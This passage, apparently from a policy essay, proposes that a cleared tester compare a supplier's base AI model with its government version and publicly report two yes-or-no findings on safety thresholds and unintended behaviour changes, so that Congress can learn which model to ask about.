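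A cleared tester could cover some of that gap by running the base model and the government version on the same tasks. The tester would then publish two yes-or-no answers: whether the government version had crossed any threshold in the supplier's safety framework that the base model had not, and whether its behaviour had changed in ways the supplier did not intend. The scores and test questions could stay secret. Adversaries would learn a little from a "yes", but Congress would also learn which model to ask about.
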